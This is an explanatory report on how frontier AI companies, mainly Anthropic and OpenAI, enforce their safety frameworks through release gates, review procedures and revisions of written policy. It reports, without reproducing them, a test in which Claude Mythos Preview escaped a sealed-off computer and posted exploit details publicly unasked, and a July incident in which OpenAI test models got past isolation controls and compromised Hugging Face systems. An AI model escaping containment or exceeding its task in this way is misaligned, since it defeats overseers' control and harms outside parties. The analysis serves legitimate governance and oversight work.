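# Enforcing frontier AI safety commitments: technical release gates and written policy

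## Release gates, written commitments and kinds of control

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. Since 2023, many of these companies have published frontier safety frameworks, policies that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. In most frameworks, the company promises to hold back a model with certain dangerous capabilities until safeguards are ready.

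If a model's safeguards are running late and a competitor launches next week, either a person or software could stop the company from releasing the model anyway. An executive might read the test results, look at the company's framework and refuse. Or engineers can build a release gate into the deployment system, which loads the model onto servers and passes users' requests to it. The gate stops the system from serving a model until the model meets set conditions. People still choose those conditions and decide whether the evidence satisfies them, but the gate changes what a hurried executive has to do to get around the company's promise.

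### If-then commitments

The promise has a standard form, known as an "if-then commitment." If a model has capability X, the company must have risk mitigations Y in place, and it will delay deployment or development if it needs time to prepare them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described it under that name in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank.

Karnofsky's worked example is about advice on building weapons. The "if" is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Here the model crosses it when it can coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The "then" is that the company may deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and may store it only if terrorists would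 be very unlikely to steal the weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model.

It is hard to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. Companies can't run the ideal experiment, in which novices would try to build real weapons, so they mostly run easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these tests probably can't help a novice build a weapon, but one that does well may or may not be able to. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, with the safeguards due once tests suggest that the threshold is close. The person who judges what counts as close usually works for the company that wants to launch the model. Karnofsky expected such a commitment to reduce risk if companies specified it well "and adhered to" it, and enforcement concerns the second condition.

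Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed by mid-2024. On May 21, 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to publish a framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which contains the full text, commits signatories to setting thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable unless they mitigate it. "In the extreme," they will not develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds.

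That is a strong promise, but the company making it judges whether it has been met. Signatories go ahead "only if they assess" that the remaining risk is low enough. To keep the promise, they commit to reviewing their internal governance and assigning roles, responsibilities and resources. The text's examples of technical mitigations are changes to a model's behavior and security for unreleased weights, and they don't include a mechanism that would block a release. Another clause allows each company's approach to "evolve," provided the company explains the changes publicly.

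Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. Six had published nothing, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had covered only AI that runs on its devices. The number of companies with frameworks was still 12 in September 2026. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the 12 frameworks, but not in those of Magic, Cohere and Nvidia. Most of these practices remain voluntary, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted in *International AI Safety Report* that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of them into law.

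### From finished training to public release

Companies usually release a model to one group, then to a larger one. Anthropic described this process in unusual detail for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, in its *System Card* (2026), the safety report published alongside the model. The public stage came with a newer model of the same class, whose launch Axios covered in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The last column of the table below marks where software could block a release.

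| Stage | Date in 2026 | Decision | Where software could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | February 24 | Research leadership reviewed a 24-hour check, and the model went into staff tools | The connection between staff tools and the model |
| Partner preview | April 7 | Anthropic limited access to partners working on cyber defense | The list of outside accounts that may use the model |
| Public release | June 9 | Anthropic put a new model, Fable 5, on general release with added safeguards | The setting that opens a model to all customers |

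Internal deployment, the first row, is easy to overlook. It is the use of a model inside the company that built it, and it often lasts for weeks or months before the public hears of the model. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks. A gate applied only at the public launch would not have controlled that use. Kwon and Casper (2026) found in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that American and European rules concentrate on systems that outsiders use.

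With earlier models, Anthropic had let staff use a new version as soon as the tests run during training looked good enough. This time it first kept the model out of its agentic tools, programs such as Claude Code that let a model act on a computer on its own. For 24 hours only a small group had access. A team drawn from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen assessments in parallel, which included replaying a week of real coding requests through the model and trying to get it to steal its own weights. The team summarized the results in one recommendation, and Anthropic lifted the block after research leadership reviewed it. In its account, Anthropic names the people who had to be satisfied but doesn't say whether software held the model back or staff simply followed an instruction.

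The check found no sign of coherent hidden goals, but it missed the worst behavior that emerged later. Anthropic later observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a sealed-off computer and send the researcher a message. The model did both, then posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites without being asked. Such behavior was rare and tended to appear in long working sessions, which the team could not reproduce well in a day.

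Anthropic states in a footnote that its April decision to hold Mythos Preview back from the public did not stem from the requirements of its framework, although it looks like the result of an if-then commitment. Executives used their discretion cautiously, but nothing guarantees that they will do so next time.

By June, Anthropic had safeguards it was willing to rely on. According to the company, it released one new model in two forms. Fable 5 is available to everyone and has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 is available to a few trusted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. These safeguards act on individual requests, whereas a release gate acts earlier, controlling whether customers can reach the model at all. Having the request-level safeguards switched on could be one condition for opening the gate.

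### The vocabulary of controls

Auditors, banks and software engineers have worked for decades on how to make people follow rules they have good reason to break. They call any arrangement that does this a control, and the terms below come from them.

The most important difference between controls is when they act. A preventive control stops an action before it happens, like a subway turnstile that stays shut until the passenger pays. A detective control finds the action afterwards, like an inspector who catches a fare dodger on a moving train. Detection is often good enough for reversible mistakes. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, though it can't undo what users have already done with it, and it can't get the weights back once it has published them.

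Preventive controls differ in how hard they are to get past. A hard block automatically refuses an action, and the person attempting it cannot dismiss the refusal. For example, a cash machine won't pay out more than the daily limit. A soft block is a warning you can click away, such as an email program asking whether you forgot the attachment. A release gate is a preventive control, and a company can build it as either a hard block or a soft one.

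Other controls involve more people. Segregation of duties means dividing a task so that nobody can both carry out an action and approve it. For example, an employee who files an expense claim does not sign it off. Multi-party authorization is a technical rule that an action needs approval from two or more people. Some safe-deposit boxes, for example, open only when the customer and the bank clerk both turn their keys. The lock enforces that requirement, whereas a segregation rule may exist only on paper.

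Technical release gates and written policies are both vulnerable to management override, in which senior people use their authority to set aside a control that binds everyone else. For example, a shop owner might take cash from the till without a receipt, which would get a cashier fired. A second approval adds little protection if both approvers report to the person who wants the release approved.

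Real emergencies call for exceptions, and a sensible system plans for them. Break-glass access lets someone bypass a control in an emergency, and each use is logged and reviewed afterwards. The name comes from the pane over a fire-door release, which anyone can break, but doing so sets off an alarm and the person will be asked why.

Finally, a gate needs machine-readable evidence. An attestation is a signed, machine-checkable statement that a specific file was tested or reviewed. It is similar to a car's inspection certificate that carries the chassis number and is checked by the licensing office's computer before the registration is renewed. The certificate is valid only for that car, so a gate should likewise not accept an attestation for last month's version of a model when checking this month's.

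### Design and operation

Auditors first assess a control's design, asking whether it would prevent or catch the problem if everyone followed it as described. They then assess whether it operates in practice, usually by sampling past transactions and checking that someone with the necessary authority and knowledge carried out the control each time. For example, requiring two signatures on every company check is a sound design. But if the second signatory signs a whole book of blank checks before going on vacation, the control has stopped operating, even though every check still has two signatures.

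Anthropic's 24-hour window had the opposite problem. The team ran the assessments, and leadership saw the findings before lifting the block. But the design allowed too little time and too few long sessions to bring out the behavior that mattered, so making the block harder to dismiss would not have helped.

For many frameworks, an outside auditor would struggle to get as far as testing whether the controls work in practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed 12 frameworks and found commitments so vague that it is difficult to establish whether a company has kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use at its peers would score 54%, three times the median. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits five leading companies with fuller frameworks, but describes the documents as having "weak teeth," sometimes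 without numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that companies have set their thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification. This is a problem for anyone who wants to replace promises with software, because a release gate can only check a condition that someone has written down.

### Four questions for every case

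The cases that follow come from AI companies, banks and trading firms, and the controls in them look very different from one another. Four questions make them comparable:

1. Does the control act before the event?
2. Can the person under pressure dismiss it?
3. Who can change the rule?
4. Who finds out?

The 24-hour window took effect before the model reached staff tools. Research leadership, which presumably wanted to use the model, reviewed the findings before the block was lifted. Anthropic created the step and could drop it, though it has said it will repeat it for future models. Outsiders learned of the window six weeks later, from the company's own report.

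Changes to a commitment deserve as much suspicion as violations, because a company that can't meet a commitment can rewrite it instead of violating it. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since 2023, according to METR's *Published company policies*. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared 12 pairs of successive framework versions, commitment by commitment. Excluding entirely new commitments, 75% of the material changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document.

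For the eight pairs where the company published some account of its revision, Zhu checked whether that account told readers which commitment had changed and in which direction. In 64% of cases it did not. The figure drops to 30% if mentioning the general area of the change counts as enough. On the stricter standard, weakened commitments went unannounced more often than strengthened ones (70% against 52%). The exact percentages are uncertain because language models did much of the coding and no second person coded independently, but the direction was the same when other models repeated a sample of the work.

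One of these changes was to Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The older version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of what would count. The newer one refers to "historical rates" without giving a number. In its announcement, the company said it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

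## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: who can stop a release

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to train or release a dangerous model before it had adequate safeguards. Under the rewritten policy, it promises to publish an assessment of the risks. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether to go ahead.

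### Nine versions

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. It grouped those measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). When a model crossed a capability threshold, Anthropic had to apply the next level of protection, such as ASL-3, or hold the model back.

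Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on February 24, 2026, the day Claude Mythos Preview went into internal use. It separated what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should do from what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors. The most demanding safeguards are now in the recommendations for all developers. Anthropic writes in the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

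| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | First policy, with a list of required controls for each safety level |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Same promise, but with more flexible tests and safeguards |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programs; two separate thresholds for AI research |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Narrower security standard for ASL-3 |
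| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Regular risk reports and public safety goals in place of the promise to hold models back |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research; explicit freedom to pause voluntarily |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Power for an outside trust to request external reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | New wording on novel biological and chemical weapons, and on reports about single models |
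| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Another revision of the AI research threshold; fewer staff see fully unredacted reports |

One recommendation comes close to a control on management override. Anthropic thinks that once AI can automate AI research, a developer will probably need controls or monitoring to stop employees, "up to and including the company's CEO," from misusing models internally. Anthropic recommends this to the industry but does not promise to do it alone.

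### The procedure in version 3.4

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its public models and on any internal ones that it judges to pose significantly greater risks than those it has already covered. The report goes through four steps:

1. Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Colleagues look for weak methods, gaps and missing evidence. The company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
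3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report with the comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for training and release plans.
4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects a majority of the directors.

The board and the Trust normally learn of a decision after it is made. They see the internal comments, so a director can tell whether the company's own experts objected. The procedure can therefore help them detect a decision they dislike, but they have to find another way to reverse it. Version 3.4 contains no rule for resolving a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer, and no technical mechanism to keep a model offline until both have signed.

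The procedure also does not run before every launch. Anthropic can release a model between two Risk Reports, but it must publish a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. If it deploys a riskier model internally between reports, it must assess in the next report whether that decision still seems reasonable. The closest thing to a gate on a single release is the officer's duty to approve "relevant" deployment decisions. The same officer makes judgment calls about interpreting the policy.

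The board and the Trust must approve a report only when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. If Anthropic concluded that its new model could help terrorists but that a competitor's model already could, both bodies would have to agree before it relied on that comparison. If the chief executive and the officer conclude that the risk is low in itself, they don't need this approval. Management's own conclusion therefore determines whether the board and the Trust have a veto, which gives management a reason to conclude that the risk is low in itself.

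Other clauses help people find out about a bad decision. At least 200 employees see the full report. Staff can report violations anonymously, and a complaint about the officer goes to at least one board member. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether it made the right decisions. Anthropic must also either keep the safeguards it describes in a Risk Report or track and report noteworthy deviations, so it can drop a safeguard and still comply if it discloses the change.

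The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

### Where Anthropic still promises to delay

In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors. The promise covers only "highly capable" models, meaning those Anthropic has concluded are past its threshold for automating AI research.

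If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay training and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard that would take few resources to copy, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

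Neither promise looks likely to take effect soon. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), which makes clear evidence of a lead hard to obtain. The other promise applies only if every competitor is careful, so one careless company would keep it from applying. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

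### How Anthropic has followed its own rules

In October 2024, after a year under the policy, Anthropic reported four ways it had fallen short. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It had replaced the autonomy tests specified in the policy without updating the policy, though an ambiguous clause could be read as requiring an update. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. In one domain, the tests weren't designed to establish the safety buffer the policy called for, which was meant to allow for a sixfold increase in scale.

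Anthropic judged that the four cases posed minimal risk, and a three-day delay is hardly alarming. But in three of them, the company's remedy was to change the text of the policy. For example, it extended the deadline from three months to six because it had found that rushing made the tests worse. That may well be true, but it also means that Anthropic responded to missing a deadline by extending it.

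On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to prevent theft of model weights. The standard had exempted Anthropic from protecting against only the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The exemption now covered all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic activated the standard later that month.

Anthropic reasoned that ASL-3 mainly guards against large numbers of amateurs getting hold of an unguarded model, and that they are more likely to do so with a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than through theft by one of a few employees. It also planned other barriers, including multi-party authorization for access to the weights. Still, it weakened the standard in the same month it had to meet it. JPMorgan did something similar in 2012, when a new risk model brought a portfolio back under its limit.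 Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls that colleagues had disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required protection against sophisticated employees with authorized access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time Anthropic had.

By early 2026 Anthropic was struggling to determine whether its models had crossed some thresholds. On February 10 it decided, partly on the basis of a staff survey, that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below a threshold for automating AI research. But it conceded that ruling out that the model had crossed it required assessments "more subjective than we would like." Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how a model with goals of its own might cause harm and how the company had reduced that risk. Anthropic published a report on sabotage even though it had decided that the model was below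 the threshold.

In April 2026 Anthropic was accused of discussing the risks of Mythos Preview later than its policy required. The public system card appeared six weeks after staff began using the model. Under version 3.4 of the policy, the company has 30 days to publish an analysis of an internal model whose risks significantly exceed those it has already analyzed in public. The 30 days start when Anthropic determines that the model poses such risks, which may be well after staff start using it, so an outsider who knows only the date of first use can't tell whether the company is late. Anthropic also revised its approach to these separate reports in May, so the current wording doesn't establish what the policy required in April.

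### METR's reviews and the November threshold

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gave outsiders more information. Its first part covers misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic based its case on eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others are that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company's protections would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

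On October 20, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models couldn't yet do enough damage and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

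The reviewers had seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was limited, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it asked for no redactions. If the reviewers are right, the argument for safety gets weaker with each more capable model, and the people who decide on releases will have less room for error.

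The report's other main subject was automated AI research, where Anthropic's models can meet the threshold in two ways. The first is if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing more of the research, in a way that suggests progress will speed up further.

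Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly gain. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, two such years fit into one, and the gain is 9 × 9 = 81. In July, Anthropic clarified that AI assistance doesn't count if it only offsets a slowdown from other causes and leaves the overall pace unchanged.

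METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, was based on far more access, including extensive private data. METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. It also found that the August report had understated the acceleration. In a companion assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up.

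Five days later, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its stock market listing to declare that the threshold had been met. It based this finding on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The day before the amendment, it had released Claude Mythos 5.2 with a system card stating that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's whole research program.

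Crossing this threshold does not block anything by itself. Once it is crossed, Anthropic plans to complete ambitious security research projects, log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for problems, and test its models more systematically for misalignment. It must also obtain an outside review of any Risk Report that covers a highly capable model and omits information important for judging the risk. But the reviewer may receive the report up to a week after the board and the Trust do and then has 30 days to comment, by which time the chief executive and the officer have ordinarily made their decision.

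Even the compulsory review may not apply yet. A model counts as highly capable only when Anthropic concludes that that specific model crosses the threshold, and Anthropic had just said that Mythos 5.2 did not. The promises to delay depend on the same definition. Anthropic could therefore tell investors that it had reached one of the most serious thresholds in its policy and still keep selling all its models.

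### Karnofsky's case for reports that don't block

Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0. He defended the new policy on the day of its release, speaking only for himself. He had pushed for the change for about a year and wrote that he was "affirmatively excited" about it.

Part of Karnofsky's case is that version 2 made it harder to be candid about risk. If Anthropic had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down alone, which could have done the company great damage. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities," and similar pressure to declare the safeguards on track. He doesn't think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure and wanted it gone. Someone writing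 a Risk Report only has to describe the risk, and can reach an unwelcome conclusion without shutting down the company's main business.

He also thinks the requirements at the higher safety levels were impossible to meet. Staff understood them to include protecting model weights against state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such defenses in that time without pausing development, possibly for years. In practice, staff could either pursue projects that were unlikely to succeed or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

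Karnofsky also values flexibility because people write commitments before they know what will be useful. The old policy led Anthropic to put great effort into limiting how fast data could leave its systems, so that a thief would struggle to copy the model weights. Karnofsky calls that a reasonable bet, but worries that duller security work, which would have helped against many more kinds of attack, suffered as a result. People who have to carry out a rule they find unreasonable may follow its wording but miss its purpose, or turn against safety rules in general.

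Karnofsky believes that several companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. He also doubts that a pause would alarm governments, because there is a wide gap between failing to prove that a model is safe and proving that it is dangerous. For example, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a large randomized trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky fears that a company that paused on the basis of such evidence would mostly look as though it was raising a false alarm.

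He expects reports and public goals to influence staff even without a threat to halt training. His best example is Anthropic's work on making its models resist jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons, which took years of cooperation between busy teams with different priorities. He credits the old policy for that cooperation, chiefly because everyone knew that leadership had publicly backed the goal. Once Anthropic had published a report on these safeguards, employees who wanted to loosen one would remind each other that they'd have to explain the change in the next edition. Missing a goal still means embarrassment, annoyed executives and a worse performance review. He compares the new goals to a runner trying to beat a personal record, which he thinks produces a faster time than chasing the world record.

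Karnofsky considered leaving the old promise in place until Anthropic had to invoke its escape clause, which allowed for rivals that didn't make similar commitments. He decided that dropping the promise at the last moment would look worse than an orderly revision, and that other companies would learn they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. If regulators conclude from the new policy that they "can't leave this up to the companies," he thinks they are right. He also concedes that nothing in the policy forces Anthropic, or a company that copies it, to write a good report. He relies on outsiders to compare the reports and complain about bad ones.

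November's events give his argument about candor some support. Anthropic announced that it had crossed a threshold, which he says version 2 would have put it under enormous pressure to deny. But the announcement came in a securities filing, where misleading investors carries legal risks, and days after METR had said publicly that Anthropic might have crossed the threshold months earlier. In August, with the new policy in force and no automatic pause to fear, Anthropic had still published a report that understated the acceleration. A company about to sell shares has reasons besides avoiding a pause to play down a risk.

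### The withdrawn promise

Critics reply that Anthropic withdrew a promise after other people had relied on it. Karnofsky partly agrees. He writes that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but that readers could easily mistake it for a binding commitment to pause, and he holds Anthropic responsible for that impression.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) shows, perhaps unintentionally, how much such a reputation is worth. He describes recruiting thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Someone who took the job in 2024 because of a promise to hold back dangerous models can't go back and decide again. Anthropic gained recruits and reputation from the promise early, but would have had to hold back models only on reaching the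 higher thresholds. It withdrew the promise when its leaders thought those thresholds might be less than two years away.

Governments also had reason to rely on it. Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments, in which the promise to hold back a model with intolerable risks did not depend on what competitors did.

Researchers at GovAI, an institute that studies AI governance, narrowly sided with Karnofsky. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. But GovAI notes that the new reports still rely largely on the company's own account, and it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their promises. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was less forgiving in October. His *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) credits the company with bold stands that required substantial sacrifice,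 but argues that a developer can be "insufficient to meet the moment" even if it is the best one available.

Karnofsky had predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this one. Anthropic has since slowed down, though no policy required it to. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. It had also limited the internal use of one model while it did more testing and strengthened its monitoring (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to work on security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

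These are real setbacks, and executives who cared only about speed would not have accepted them, but they are smaller than the word "pause" suggests. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that smaller-scale research continued and will make up some of the lost time, but far from all. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the shares rose on the news, so investors did not seem to mind.

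The executives who ordered the delay can also end it. Amodei said he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January, but he set no public test for that progress. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research into more capable ones. Amodei recommends that legislators require at least 60 days.

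## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6 Astra

While Anthropic was dropping its promise to hold back dangerous models, OpenAI kept a stricter one. Its Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to stop developing a model, not just delay its release, if the model reaches the highest level of danger before the company has worked out what protections that level needs. OpenAI first had to apply this rule in August 2026, to GPT-6 Astra. It paused some of its work, tightened security and released the model less than four weeks later.

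### High, Critical and who decides

OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), was in force during all the events below. It tracks abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

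Each area has two capability thresholds. A model at the High level makes an existing danger significantly worse. In cybersecurity, for example, it might automate whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys such a model.

A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit zero-days, flaws that a program's makers don't know about, in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. Such a model could do damage from inside the company, so OpenAI needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to sell the model. In all three areas, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and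 security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

The framework contains no Critical standard. Its appendix gives example safeguards only for High models, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models became Critical.

An internal Safety Advisory Group reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. It can decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster." The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them, a power that Anthropic's policy does not state explicitly.

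Whoever approves the model also appoints the people who examine it and is free to ignore them, although splitting the two roles resembles segregation of duties. A chief executive who ignored the examiners wouldn't be overriding a control, because the framework gives leadership that right.

OpenAI can also lower its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet that last condition with very few.

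Rivals can also affect a decision less visibly. When the advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI doesn't have to announce it if this factor decides the outcome.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the release lacked safeguards that the framework required. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous and required less than the group thought.

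The clause appears in a table that lists each threshold's risk in one column and its safeguards in the next. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, one safeguards entry begins "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" and applies to "large-scale internal deployment." OpenAI lists these safeguards separately from protections against malicious users.

Taken by itself, the clause has two conditions: the model must be High in cybersecurity, and OpenAI must be using it internally on a large scale. OpenAI had accepted that the model met the first condition, and a coding model at a software company likely meets the second.

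The case for a narrower duty rests on the risk column, where OpenAI explains that a High model could get around the company's monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. If the safeguards exist to address that combination, a model without long-range autonomy doesn't need them.

The narrower reading is possible, but it fits badly with the rest of the document. OpenAI's appendix lists several ways to meet the misalignment standard, and the first is to show with tests that the model can't act autonomously. OpenAI can therefore use the safeguards report to argue that a model isn't autonomous enough to be dangerous, as evidence that it has met the requirement. On the narrower reading, the same argument would mean that the requirement never applied, and nobody would have to write it up. OpenAI also conceded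 in the framework that its threat models for long-range autonomy were not yet mature, so a supposed lack of autonomy is a weak reason to skip a safeguard.

An engineer writing this condition into a release gate would have had to ask before the launch which reading was right. Instead, the question came up after OpenAI had released the model, and OpenAI answered it.

This part of the framework was known to be vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post about version 2, called the High standard "super vague" and said it was very unclear how much assurance would be enough for either misuse or misalignment. So even if the two sides had agreed that the misalignment safeguards were compulsory, they could still have disagreed about whether OpenAI had them.

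The dispute was partly legal because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. No regulator appears to have ruled publicly on which reading is correct.

In May OpenAI published a second document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI names it as its official framework under the California law and as the public summary of the framework it needs under the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

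The new document is broader in some ways. It counts a risk as systemic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, far below the older framework's threshold of thousands of deaths. It also adds harmful manipulation and loss of control as dangers. Its descriptions of the top two cybersecurity tiers match High and Critical almost word for word. But its table of tiers has no column for safeguards, so it omits both the disputed misalignment clause and the instruction to halt development. Instead, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. If California's law holds a company only to the document it designates, the more specific promises in the older framework may now be harder to enforce than those in the new document.

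### The July incident

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that in July, models OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Critics said that the Critical rule to halt development already applied, and the framework gives them some support. The models had gone after an outside company, Hugging Face, without even a broad instruction from OpenAI to do so. The framework also bases threshold decisions on all the available evidence, not only test scores, and calls for extra safeguards on models that OpenAI merely forecasts will become Critical. The reduced safeguards do not help OpenAI's case, because the framework measures what a model can do with its refusals largely removed.

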